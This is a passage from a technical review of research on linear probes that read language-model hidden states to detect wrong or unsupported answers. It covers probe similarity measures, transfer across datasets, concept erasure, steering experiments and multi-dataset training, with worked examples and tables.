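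*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, extended the test to three models, four layers of the largest one and 24 datasets. The weighted cosine had an R² of at least 0.93 in every setting, while the R² of ordinary cosine ranged from 0.06 to 0.72. When the researchers dropped the correlations between dimensions and kept only the variances, as in the two-number example, the weighted cosine's R² on the truth datasets fell from 0.98 to 0.44 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

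### Why the fit is so close

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte also proved why the relationship is nearly a straight line. Let δ be the difference between the mean hidden states of the two classes in the test data, and let W be the average covariance within the classes. For a transferred probe with weights w, define

s = w·δ / √(wᵀWw).

This is the gap between the average scores of the two classes, measured in standard deviations of the scores within a class. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, s determines the AUROC:

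AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The other half of the argument assumes that the two classes are equally common and that the comparison probe is the best possible linear one for the test data, with weights v = W⁻¹δ. The total covariance is then Σ = W + δδᵀ/4, because the gap between the class means adds to the spread within the classes. Let z be the comparison probe's own value of s. Multiplying out the first product gives

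wᵀΣv = (w·δ)(1 + z²/4).

So the covariance between the two probes' scores depends on w only through w·δ, the gap that the transferred probe puts between the classes. Dividing by the spread of both probes' scores gives

cos_Σ(w, v) = (s/z) · √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)).

As z grows, this approaches s/√(4 + s²). Both the AUROC and the weighted cosine therefore depend on s, and they level off in similar ways as s increases, so plotting the AUROC against the weighted cosine gives nearly a straight line. Its slope near s = 0 is 1/√π, or about 0.56.

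| Separation s | Weighted cosine, large z | AUROC | Straight line: 0.5 + 0.56 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The limit s/√(4 + s²) is also the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the correct labels, coded as 0 and 1. When the comparison probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores are practically the labels, so the weighted cosine measures how well the transferred probe's scores match the labels, which is nearly what AUROC measures.

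The proof holds for any direction w, whatever the probe was trained to detect. In the follow-up, the R² was 0.94 even for a mixture of ordinary classification tasks, such as sorting reviews by sentiment and articles by topic. A close fit among truth datasets is therefore not evidence that those datasets share a truth signal.

### Conditions on the formula

The fit depends on several conditions, some of which error detection could violate. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used the difference of means for the comparison probe, the R² fell from 0.98 to 0.79, so the measure may work less well for the directions of Armstrong and colleagues. In simulations, the R² also fell when one class was much more common than the other, as correct answers often are on easy tasks.

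A single line for all datasets also requires z to be large. It was above 20 in every dataset of the follow-up, but probably because of overfitting. The researchers computed z on the same examples they used to fit the comparison probe, and there were fewer examples than dimensions. In that case, a linear probe can usually separate its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random.

Error detectors can have a much smaller z on new data. Under the normal assumption, the AUROC of 0.85 that Orgad and colleagues' probe reached on TriviaQA corresponds to a separation of about 1.5. If no linear probe could do better there, a transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.64 would have a weighted cosine of 0.41. On a dataset where near-perfect detection is possible, a probe with the same AUROC would have a weighted cosine of 0.24. The weighted cosine would still rise with AUROC within each dataset,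 but a single line relating the two would not fit both datasets.

### Labels from the target task

Calculating the covariance requires only unlabelled hidden states, but training the comparison probe requires labelled answers from the target task. Anyone with those labels can compute the transferred probe's AUROC directly. Researchers can therefore use the weighted cosine to help explain a transfer result, but not to predict one for a task without labels.

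Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest that a method such as contrast-consistent search could find the comparison direction without labels. The method would have to find the truth direction reliably, but in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, contrast-consistent search mostly separated affirmative sentences from negated ones.

### Perpendicular probes can share a signal

A low ordinary cosine between two probes means that their training sets produced different weights. The weights may differ because of different correctness signals, random error, or differences along dimensions where the hidden states hardly vary. A high cosine is more informative, because two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are very unlikely to have a cosine as high as 0.7.

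The weighted cosine removes much of this ambiguity, but two probes can share a signal even when it is zero. In the two-direction model of Bürger and colleagues, a probe trained on affirmative sentences and one trained on negated sentences can be perpendicular and do no better than chance on each other's data. Both cosines are then zero, even though both probe directions have a component along the general truth direction g.

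## Whether failed transfer shows several correctness signals or one

Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one of their ten datasets often failed on others, and took this as evidence that models represent correctness separately for each skill. Ying and colleagues saw similar failures in their own tests but concluded that models have both general and specific truth directions.

### The argument for several signals

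The argument of Orgad and colleagues has two premises:

1. Models solve different problems with different internal mechanisms, such as circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task.
2. Probes transfer between tasks that need similar skills, but rarely between other tasks.

They infer that models also encode truthfulness through several mechanisms, each tied to a different notion of truth.

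A model that uses different mechanisms to find answers doesn't necessarily have different signals for whether those answers are right. It could recall capitals with one circuit and add numbers with another, while both circuits shifted the hidden state along the same direction when the answer was likely to be wrong, giving the model a single correctness signal. The argument for several signals therefore depends mostly on the claim about transfer, for which the evidence is mixed.

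In answer-selection experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, a direction learned from school science questions raised accuracy on world history by 13.5 to 22.4 percentage points, though the subjects have little in common. On commonsense tasks, the same direction gave lower accuracy than the model's usual choices. The researchers suggest that the commonsense signal is perpendicular to the factual one or slightly opposed to it. A perpendicular signal would be enough to explain the drop, since choosing answers along an unrelated direction amounts to guessing.

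Other results don't fit a division by skill. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on ready-made statements about cities and arithmetic, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about which country a city is in. It did much worse on equations with two or three operations, so in this case harder problems within one skill hurt transfer more than a change of skill did.

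One reason is that the hidden states separate right from wrong less clearly for the harder equations, so any linear probe would struggle. But transfer can also fail when the hidden states contain the information a probe needs. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by two cities. On lists of five cities, this probe scored 0.57, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Both tasks use the same kind of facts, but a model can judge the two-city version by checking each city, without counting. The harder statements are also longer, so length may contribute.

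### Rival explanations

A probe can fail on a new task for reasons other than the model having several correctness signals. The table lists the main possibilities and an observation that would support each one.

| Explanation for the failure | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The tasks have separate signals | A probe trained on many other tasks fails on the new one at every layer and token, while a probe trained on the new task works |
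| The probe learned a cue specific to its dataset | Transfer improves once researchers balance the cue in the training data |
| The probe learned a mixture of general and specific directions | Training on several tasks gives a direction that also works on a task left out of training |
| The shared signal is at another layer or token | Transfer succeeds at that location |

Negation shows how a cue and a badly chosen layer can together mislead a researcher. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, while in the middle layers they worked on both. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and the general truth direction explained about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues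 had analysed, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. A researcher who tested only layer 7 could have concluded that affirmative and negated statements have opposite truth signals.

The wording of the prompt also affects transfer. Poulis and colleagues repeated their tests with a question such as "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple city statements, the resulting probe directions were almost perpendicular to those trained without the question. The question also improved transfer between some tasks. Probes trained on equations with two operations transferred weakly to city statements without it, but scored 0.96 with it. Two tasks may therefore seem to have separate signals only because the prompt does not ask the model to assess correctness. However, adding the question did not fix the poor transfer to the harder counting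 tasks.

Training a new probe on the target dataset cannot show whether a model has one correctness signal or several. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on HaluEval, another dataset of right and wrong answers. These probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. They conclude that HaluEval's correctness signal was present but pointed in another direction. Two separate signals would give the same result, and so would a probe that learned a difference in style between HaluEval's right and wrong answers.

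Transfer to a task left out of training is the most informative of these observations. However, experiments cited in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that transfer alone does not show that a probe tracks correctness. A probe that tracked only the model's confidence could also transfer widely. The experiments used cases where objective correctness conflicts with the model's own judgement.

### Why a mixture transfers unevenly

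If probes learn mixtures, a probe with a large specific part should transfer worse than one with a small specific part. Suppose that right and wrong answers to tasks A and B differ by 2 units along a shared direction. They also differ by 1 unit along a direction specific to A, or by 6 units along one specific to B. The three directions are perpendicular, and the hidden states vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The best probe for a task then weights each direction by how far it separates that task's answers. With normally distributed scores, the AUROC is again Φ(s/√2), where s is the separation:

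| Trained on | Tested on | Separation s | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 | 0.94 |
| B | B | √(2² + 6²) = 6.32 | 1.00 |
| A | B | (2 × 2) / 2.24 = 1.79 | 0.90 |
| B | A | (2 × 2) / 6.32 = 0.63 | 0.67 |

The probe trained on B does better on B and worse on A, because most of its weight is on a direction that is useless for A.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a pattern like this for a verification signal, which predicts the result of a model's check of its own answer. A probe trained on natural language inference scored 0.934 on TriviaQA, where TriviaQA's own probe scored 0.986. The TriviaQA probe scored only 0.587 on natural language inference, where that task's own probe scored 0.868. The paper interprets this to mean that the inference probe found a general feature, while the trivia probe was too specific.

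A mixture explains why transfer works at all and why it is uneven, but the simple model above cannot produce a difference this large. In that model, the two transferred separations differ by the same factor as the two tasks' own separations, which is about 2 here, whereas the reported AUROCs imply a factor of about 7. The tasks may also differ in how much their hidden states vary, or one probe may have been noisier than the other.

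### The spectrum hypothesis

Ying and colleagues propose the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, which holds that hidden states contain truth directions of every degree of generality. Some work for all kinds of statement, some for several kinds and some for only one. A probe trained on one dataset may learn a sum of these directions, so it can fail on other datasets even if a general direction exists, and succeed on them even if specific directions also exist.

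Ying and colleagues' main evidence for a general direction is a probe trained on all their datasets together. On each dataset, it did about as well as the best probe trained on a single dataset, even on the sycophantic lies and the statements made under an instruction to be dishonest, where probes trained on the five ordinary types of truth had failed. They conclude that those probes failed because they had not fully recovered the general direction.

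### A joint probe with nothing shared

A probe can succeed on every dataset in its training data without finding anything that the datasets share. Suppose that task 1 represents correctness along u₁ and task 2 along u₂, two perpendicular directions of length 1. Let y be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The relevant part of the hidden state is then y·u₁ in task 1 and y·u₂ in task 2. The probe w = u₁ + u₂ gives these scores:

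- In task 1, w·(y·u₁) = y.
- In task 2, w·(y·u₂) = y.
- In task 3, which uses a third perpendicular direction u₃, w·(y·u₃) = 0.

The probe is perfect on both training tasks and useless on task 3. A probe can therefore succeed on both training tasks by using either a common signal or a sum of separate ones, and testing it on task 3 can show which it uses.

A probe that sums two directions can work even when one dataset reverses another's signal. When a prompt tells the model to be dishonest, the statements that count as honest are false. Let y now be +1 for a statement that counts as honest. If literal truth lies along g, it contributes −y·g to the hidden state. Suppose the instruction also adds 2y·u, where u is a new direction. The probe g + u then scores y on ordinary statements and −y + 2y = y on the reversed ones.

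Adding more tasks makes a sum of separate signals less accurate, because the probe also collects random variation from every direction it includes. If each task's own probe separates the classes by z standard deviations, the sum of n perpendicular directions separates them by z/√n. With z = 6, this gives:

| Tasks in the sum | Separation | AUROC on trained tasks | AUROC on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
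| 1 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

A joint probe that performed as well as each task's own probe across many difficult tasks would therefore be some evidence of a shared signal. Ying and colleagues' datasets are too easy to help much, since each dataset's own probe scores above 0.95.

Probes trained on only one of the five ordinary types of truth also worked on the others, which a direction specific to that type could not do. This is better evidence for a general direction than the joint probe provides, though cues shared by the generated statements could also explain the transfer. For sycophantic lies, the evidence for a general direction comes from probes whose training data included such lies.

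Ying and colleagues themselves suggest in their discussion that universal directions may be "superpositions of domain-specific ones", which would make them sums like u₁ + u₂.

### Collecting directions by repeated projection

To look for general and specific directions separately, Ying and colleagues adapted a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove information such as gender from word vectors. The method, iterative nullspace projection, repeats three steps:

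1. Train a linear classifier with weights w to predict the label.
2. Remove each vector's component along w, by replacing h with h − (w·h / |w|²)w.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and continue until none does better than guessing.

The old classifier gives every changed vector a score of zero, but a new one may still work because several directions can each contain part of the information. In the original experiment, a linear classifier identified gender with 100% accuracy before the procedure and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, so the vectors retained nonlinear information about gender.

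Ying and colleagues applied the method in stages, collecting the directions it removed. They trained a probe on all datasets at once, saved its direction, projected it out and repeated this until they had five directions. They then did the same for smaller groups of datasets, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional statements. Finally, they trained probes on each dataset alone, using what was left of the hidden states. The paper's main text lists 14 shared directions removed before this last stage, but an appendix figure gives 21.

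The first direction trained on all datasets ranged in accuracy from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test of lying about insider trading. The next few directions also did well across datasets. In the last stage, most directions were accurate on the dataset they came from and near chance on the others.

The general directions face the same objection as the joint probe, because every dataset contributed to their training. Finding several of them also doesn't prove that there are several signals. Suppose there is only one signal, with true statements at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), but random error gives the first probe the weights (1, 1). Projecting out that direction moves the statements to (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and a new probe with weights (1, −1) separates them perfectly. Both probes work and they are perpendicular, but they use the same signal.

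The last stage is better evidence for specific directions, since the information found there predicts the labels in one dataset but not in others. But that information may not concern truth, because a wording pattern that separates true from false statements in only one dataset would produce the same result. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their generated statements may contain such patterns.

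### Erasing one type of truth

The other erasure method comes from *LEACE* (2023) and takes its name from the paper's title, short for least-squares concept erasure. It removes all linear information about a label in one operation, while changing the hidden states as little as possible. It works in four steps:

1. Subtract the mean hidden state and rescale the space so that the data vary equally in all directions, which is called whitening.
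2. Find the direction along which the whitened hidden states correlate with the label, and take each state's component along it.
3. Reverse the whitening of that component.
4. Subtract the result from the original hidden state.

For a label with two values, such as true and false, the operation reduces to

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where μ is the mean hidden state, δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance of the data, provided that Σ has an inverse. Suppose that correct examples average (3, 2) and incorrect ones (1, 2), with equal numbers of each and no correlation between the two numbers. Then δ = (2, 0) and μ = (2, 2), and the operation replaces the first number with 2. For example, (3.5, 1) becomes (2, 1).

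Afterwards, both classes have the same mean. *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess exactly when the class means are equal, for any convex loss such as the one in logistic regression. Equal means do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. For example, if four correct answers score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four wrong ones all score 0, both groups average 0 but the AUROC is 0.75.

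Ying and colleagues erased one of the five types of truth at a time, then trained new probes on every dataset. Probes for the erased type fell to an AUROC of about 0.5. Probes for the other types stayed almost perfect on their own data. When transferred, they still worked on some datasets but failed completely on others.

This rules out a single direction that contains all the truth information for every type, because erasing it for one type would have erased it for all. The types could still share a large part of this information. For a label with two values, the method removes at most one direction in the whitened space. If the random variation is equal in all directions and the mean differences for two types have a cosine of c, erasing the direction for one type leaves the other with √(1 − c²) of its separation. With c = 0.9, that is 44%, so a type with an original separation of 6 would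 keep 2.6, which still gives an AUROC of 0.97.

The uneven transfer is more informative. If there were only one general direction plus one specific direction per type, erasing the general direction should weaken transfer between all the remaining types. Instead, some pairs still transfer well and others fail, which suggests that some directions are shared within groups of types. Ying and colleagues fitted a model in which each group of datasets could have its own directions. In the best fit, most of the information was in directions shared by groups of three to six datasets. The model treats AUROC above chance as a sum of contributions from the shared directions, which is a rough approximation because AUROC cannot exceed 1.

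Erasure also cannot show how many correctness signals there are within one dataset. Cho and colleagues removed the correctness direction for TruthfulQA from five models, and the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51, about chance. They note that removing one direction can have this effect whether the model uses one dimension or eight. To estimate the number, they swapped parts of the hidden states between correct and incorrect examples and checked whether the predicted label flipped. The swaps worked best with one to five dimensions. Correctness may therefore occupy more than one direction even within one dataset, though they did not test whether the same dimensions work for other tasks.

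### Steering with general and specific directions

A direction can predict correctness without affecting what the model writes. To test for an effect, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which means that they changed its hidden states along a chosen direction and measured how its output probabilities shifted. They used 1,024 factual questions from a verified version of SimpleQA. For each question they paired the correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, and computed

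log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻).

They then subtracted a truth direction, multiplied by two, at layer 15 and measured the change in this difference. The average change was +0.05 for the 14 dataset-specific directions and −0.07 for the general direction. With natural logarithms, this means that subtracting the specific directions made the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one, while subtracting the general direction made it about 7% less probable.

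These effects are small. Steering had almost no effect where the model initially preferred the wrong answer. In the tenth of questions where the model most strongly preferred the correct answer, the specific directions raised the difference by about 0.10 and the general one lowered it by about 0.11. Steering therefore mostly changed how strongly the model preferred answers it already had right. Effects this small should also be compared with those of random directions. Cho and colleagues made this comparison when they steered Qwen2-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA. Their learned direction changed the error rate by 9.1 percentage points between the two extremes of steering, while a random direction changed it by 0.8 points. The learned direction came from the same dataset as the test questions, so the experiment does not show whether a general direction would also work.

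Testing on SimpleQA probably favoured the specific directions, because it contains factual questions and several of those directions came from datasets of simple facts. The general direction also had to fit sycophantic lies, and Ying and colleagues found that the direction specific to sycophancy hurt even more than the general one. The ranking might be different on a test of sycophancy.

If the general direction were a sum of specific ones, steering with it would push the model partly along the factual direction and partly along the sycophancy direction, which could explain its negative effect. But the result is also compatible with a single common signal that a probe can detect and the model does not use to choose its answers. Steering with each component of the general direction separately, on test questions of each kind, would help distinguish these explanations.

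### The version of the claim that survives

Orgad and colleagues' conclusion can mean that each skill has its own correctness signal, with nothing shared between skills. This strong version is hard to reconcile with the transfer from arithmetic to city statements or among Ying and colleagues' five types. However, those tests used ready-made statements, so they don't show whether the signals in a model's own answers are equally shared. Cho and colleagues found that joint training also improved detection on datasets left out of training, but they too used supplied answers.

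The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that hidden states contain some information about correctness that works across tasks and some that works only for one task or a group of tasks. A probe trained on a single dataset learns whichever mixture best separates correct from incorrect examples, and nothing in its training favours the part that transfers. These groups of tasks need not match human categories such as factual recall or arithmetic, since difficulty, answer format and the prompt also affect which tasks a probe transfers between.

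This version of the claim is about the information that linear probes can find. To support the stronger claim that models have separate mechanisms for judging correctness, experiments would need to disrupt a model's error detection on one skill while leaving it intact on others, using the model's own answers.

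## Training one detector on many datasets

A probe trained on a single dataset can rely on any cue that separates right from wrong answers there. Training on many datasets should make this harder, because a cue found only in trivia answers helps less than a signal that also works on summaries and arithmetic. The best test is a task outside the training data, since the probe can do well on its training tasks by combining cues that each work on only one of them.

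### From one task to four

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried this with the predictor they had made by fine-tuning a whole 52-billion-parameter model. It estimates from the question alone how likely the model is to answer correctly. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were correct, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown, so the predictor learned to estimate success rates.

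One version of the detector was trained on TriviaQA alone and another on four tasks: TriviaQA, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage. The table gives their AUROCs for separating questions the model answered correctly more than half the time from the rest.

| Tested on | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
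| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

On GSM8K, the only task that neither version trained on, broader training raised the AUROC by 0.13. However, GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, and arithmetic was one of the three added tasks, so the gain may come from training on a similar task and have little to do with variety. The scores are also noisy, because the model solved few GSM8K problems more than half the time. The probabilities had mostly been too low, and broader training made them too high.

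Kadavath and colleagues also trained predictors of different sizes on trivia alone, and the larger ones ranked questions better on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python.

Since the predictor is never given an answer, it can only learn which questions are hard for the model. It gives every answer to a question the same score, so it could not identify the right one among several attempts.

### Forty-nine datasets

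In 2024, Liu and colleagues asked whether a linear probe could find a "universal truthfulness hyperplane", a single boundary that separates correct from incorrect outputs on any task.

For comparison, a probe trained only on TruthfulQA fell from 82.3% accuracy on that dataset to an average of 54.4% on the eight others. A difference-of-means probe trained on the same data fell from 77.1% to 50.7%, and Llama-2-7b-chat, with all its weights fine-tuned on TruthfulQA, fell from 79.5% to 56.5%. The fine-tuned model is far more flexible than a linear probe but transferred almost as poorly, so the narrow training data is a more likely cause than the probe's simplicity.

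Liu and colleagues used 14 of their 17 tasks for training. These tasks range from sentiment and paraphrase to school science and arithmetic, and contain 41 datasets with up to 800 training examples each. The three held-out tasks, which contain eight datasets, are short factual questions, summarisation, and sentence completion, where the model picks the best ending for a story or description.

The probe reads the outputs of attention heads instead of whole hidden states. An attention head is a part of a layer that collects information from earlier tokens, and its output feeds into the hidden state. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total, and each outputs 128 numbers. Liu and colleagues chose among them in four steps:

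1. Train a separate probe on each head's output at the last token, using the training examples from all 41 datasets.
2. For each dataset, find the one or two heads whose probes are most accurate on 100 validation examples.
3. Combine these choices and drop duplicates. With one head per dataset, at most 41 remain.
4. Join the outputs of the remaining heads into one long vector, and train the final probe on it.

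The number of heads to take per dataset was chosen using other examples from the training tasks, so the held-out tasks did not influence it. In a separate comparison, probes on whole-layer activations were at least 3 points less accurate on held-out tasks.

The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-2-7b-chat; guessing would score 50. The first three columns of scores are cross-task results. In the fourth, the training data also includes the other datasets from the same task. In the last, it includes the training split of every dataset, even the one tested.

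| Held-out dataset | Asking the model | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Logistic, related datasets added | Logistic, own dataset added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 56.8 | 58.5 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 67.3 |
| TriviaQA | 69.9 | 71.9 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 74.5 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 81.7 | 82.6 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 82.8 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 67.0 | 75.8 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 90.2 |
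| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | 66.0 | 71.4 | 80.7 | 85.3 | 95.9 |
| Story Cloze | 65.7 | 73.1 | 70.7 | 68.8 | 73.0 |
| HellaSwag | 56.5 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.1 | 73.8 |
| CoPA | 54.5 | 71.0 | 62.0 | 68.5 | 75.0 |
| Average | 64.8 | 70.5 | 69.2 | 71.4 | 79.1 |

Both probes average about 70% on tasks they were not trained on, which is 15 to 20 points better than the same kinds of probe trained only on TruthfulQA and about 5 points better than asking the model. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same 41 datasets gives 77.7%.

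Liu and colleagues also applied the two probes, without retraining them, to the activations of the fine-tuned model. Accuracy rose to 75.2% for logistic regression and 74.5% for the difference of means. Fine-tuning apparently moved the activations for right and wrong answers further apart along the directions the probes had found in the original model.

### Variety and volume

Accuracy on the held-out tasks generally rose as Liu and colleagues increased the number of training tasks from one to 14. The number of examples per dataset mattered much less. Ten worked about as well as 800, so roughly 400 training examples could replace more than 30,000. The method needs more labels than this suggests, because it also uses 100 validation examples per dataset to choose the heads. Still, anyone who can label only a fixed number of examples would do better to draw them from many tasks than from one.

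Fine-tuning depended even more than the probes did on having a variety of training tasks. It transferred worse than the probes from one training task but much better from many.

A wider range of topics within one task seems to help far less. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on a model's own errors. They asked Mistral 7B Instruct to write about famous people, cities, films and other subjects, split the responses into single claims, and had GPT-4o label each claim as supported or unsupported. Their detector, which they call an uncertainty head, is a small transformer that takes the model's attention weights and token probabilities as input and leaves the model itself unchanged.

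The scores in the table are PR-AUC, which summarises a detector's precision as its cutoff moves from strict to lenient. A detector that guesses at random gets a score equal to the share of unsupported claims, which varies between rows, so scores are only comparable within a row. The untrained method in the table, claim-conditioned probability, uses the model's token probabilities.

| Tested on | Guessing | Untrained method | Trained on biographies | Trained on biographies and all other topics except the one tested |
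|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Shelmanov and colleagues conclude that more diverse training data improves the detector. The table gives weak support for this, since adding six topics never raised a score by more than 0.02 and left four of the seven unchanged. A detector trained on biographies alone already transferred well to the other topics. The task was the same for every topic, with the model writing several factual claims about a well-known subject from memory. The detector may have already learned from the biographies what errors look like in that kind of writing, which would explain why adding topics helped so little.

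Shelmanov and colleagues also found that hidden states made worse inputs than attention weights. On held-out biographies, the detector scored 0.64 with attention and probabilities, and 0.59 with hidden states added. Detectors with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those with attention weights might not overfit even after ten. They attribute this to hidden states containing a lot of topic-specific information. The comparison used only biographies, so it does not show that the ranking holds after transfer.

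*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, published in August 2026, describes a similar test in which the type of error changes but the task stays the same. The task is tool calling, where a model uses another program, for example to run a search, and has to supply the right parameters. Probes were trained on some kinds of error, such as wrong values and missing parameters, and tested on others, such as values of the wrong type and tools that do not exist. For many of the models, the AUROC was above 0.75 both in this direction and when the two groups of errors were swapped. These probes had learned something more general than the errors in their training data, but the test does not show whether it would work outside tool calls.

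### How universal the direction is

The 70% cross-task accuracy that Liu and colleagues report requires some overlap between the correctness signals for the training tasks and the held-out ones, but not a single signal that covers all of them. They take the result as a positive sign that a universal hyperplane exists. However, their procedure keeps the best heads for each dataset separately, so the final probe can easily combine several signals that each help with only some tasks.

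The advantage over simpler methods is also uneven. Liu and colleagues tested two such methods, asking the model and setting a cutoff on the probability it gave the answer. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the difference of means beat both on seven of the eight datasets, but by less than 2 points on each of the three sets of factual questions. On Llama-2-13b-chat, it averaged 73.9%, only 1.2 points more than asking the model, and logistic regression did very slightly worse than asking.

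The best result came from Mistral-7b, where the difference of means reached 77.1%, nearly 13 points above the better of the two simple methods. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hyperplane becomes more pronounced in more advanced models, but three models are little evidence for such a trend. The margin is also large partly because the simple methods did poorly. Mistral-7b is a base model with no training in following instructions, and asking it whether an answer was correct gave only 59.1%.

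Adding the target dataset's own training examples raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 69.2% to 79.1%, so much of the usable information was still specific to each dataset. More than half of this gain comes from the two news summary datasets, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail. Accuracy on XSum was 64.0% without any summaries in the training data and 65.6% after Liu and colleagues added those from CNN/Daily Mail. It reached 90.2% only when they added examples from XSum itself.

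Part of the reason may be that the correct summaries came with the dataset while GPT-4 wrote the false ones, so a probe could score well by recognizing GPT-4's style. That style cannot explain everything, because GPT-4 also wrote the false CNN/Daily Mail summaries from the same instructions, and training on those barely helped. It also made two other detectors worse on XSum, where the difference of means fell from 75.8% to 67.7% and the fine-tuned model from 78.7% to 58.2%. The features that separate true from false summaries in one of these datasets seem to be misleading in the other, even though both require the same skill.

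The difference-of-means probe gained only 1.2 points on average when Liu and colleagues added each target dataset's own data to the training set. The gain may be small simply because a single dataset makes up only about 2% of the combined training data, so adding it hardly changes the average hidden state of the correct or incorrect examples. It is therefore weak evidence that the probe had already found the universal direction. Logistic regression, by contrast, can give weight to a feature that matters only in XSum while fitting the other datasets with the rest of its weights. A probe trained on XSum alone would better show how much the joint difference-of-means probe misses there.

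Two of the held-out datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, are also not entirely new, because the training tasks include versions of them in which GPT-4 expanded the short answers into full sentences. Liu and colleagues do not say whether the same questions appear in both versions. The probes do no better on these two datasets than on SciQ, which has no expanded version, so any overlap probably did not raise the average much.

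A more serious limit is that the probed model did not generate most of the wrong answers. *HACK* (2025) reports that probes are worse at detecting a model's own hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) when their training data was not specific to that model. A probe trained on supplied answers may therefore be worse at catching the errors the model makes in use. Repeating the 49-dataset experiment with the probed model's own answers would show how much of the 70% remains.

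### Pooled scores

Liu and colleagues report a separate score for each dataset. Pooling the test examples from all the datasets can make a joint detector look much better than it is.

Suppose that a model answers two equally large sets of questions, getting 90% right in the easy set and 10% right in the hard one. A useless detector gives every answer in the easy set a score of 1 and every answer in the hard set a score of 0. Within each set all scores are tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. In the pooled test, 90% of the correct answers come from the easy set and 90% of the wrong ones come from the hard set. If we pick one correct and one wrong answer at random, there are three possibilities:

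- With probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the correct answer is from the easy set and the wrong one from the hard set, so the detector ranks them correctly.
- With probability 0.18, both are from the same set. This is a tie, which counts as half.
- With probability 0.01, the correct answer is from the hard set and the wrong one from the easy set, so the detector gets the order wrong.

The pooled AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90, although the detector cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one in either set. More generally, if the model gets a share a right in the easier set and b in the harder one, the same detector has a pooled AUROC of

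1/2 + (a − b) / (2(a + b)(2 − a − b)).

With 80% and 50% correct, this is 0.66.

In *Grounding Probes* (October 2026), Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski give both kinds of score for a probe that checks whether the source text supports a response. The probe uses the hidden states of a separate model, the observer, which reads the source, the question and the finished response but writes nothing. They trained the probe on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported parts of text by six models. The dataset covers question answering, summarisation and descriptions of structured data.

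With the largest observer, Qwen2.5 14B, the AUROC was 0.894 on the pooled test set and 0.859 when averaged over the three tasks. The gap arises because errors are much more common in some tasks than in others. Unsupported content appears in 64.3% of responses in one task and 17.8% in another. The third task's share must be about 22.6%, since the tasks are equally large and the overall share is 34.9%. With these shares, a detector that could only identify the task would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.73. Only about 27% of the pairs that determine the pooled AUROC consist of two responses from the same task.

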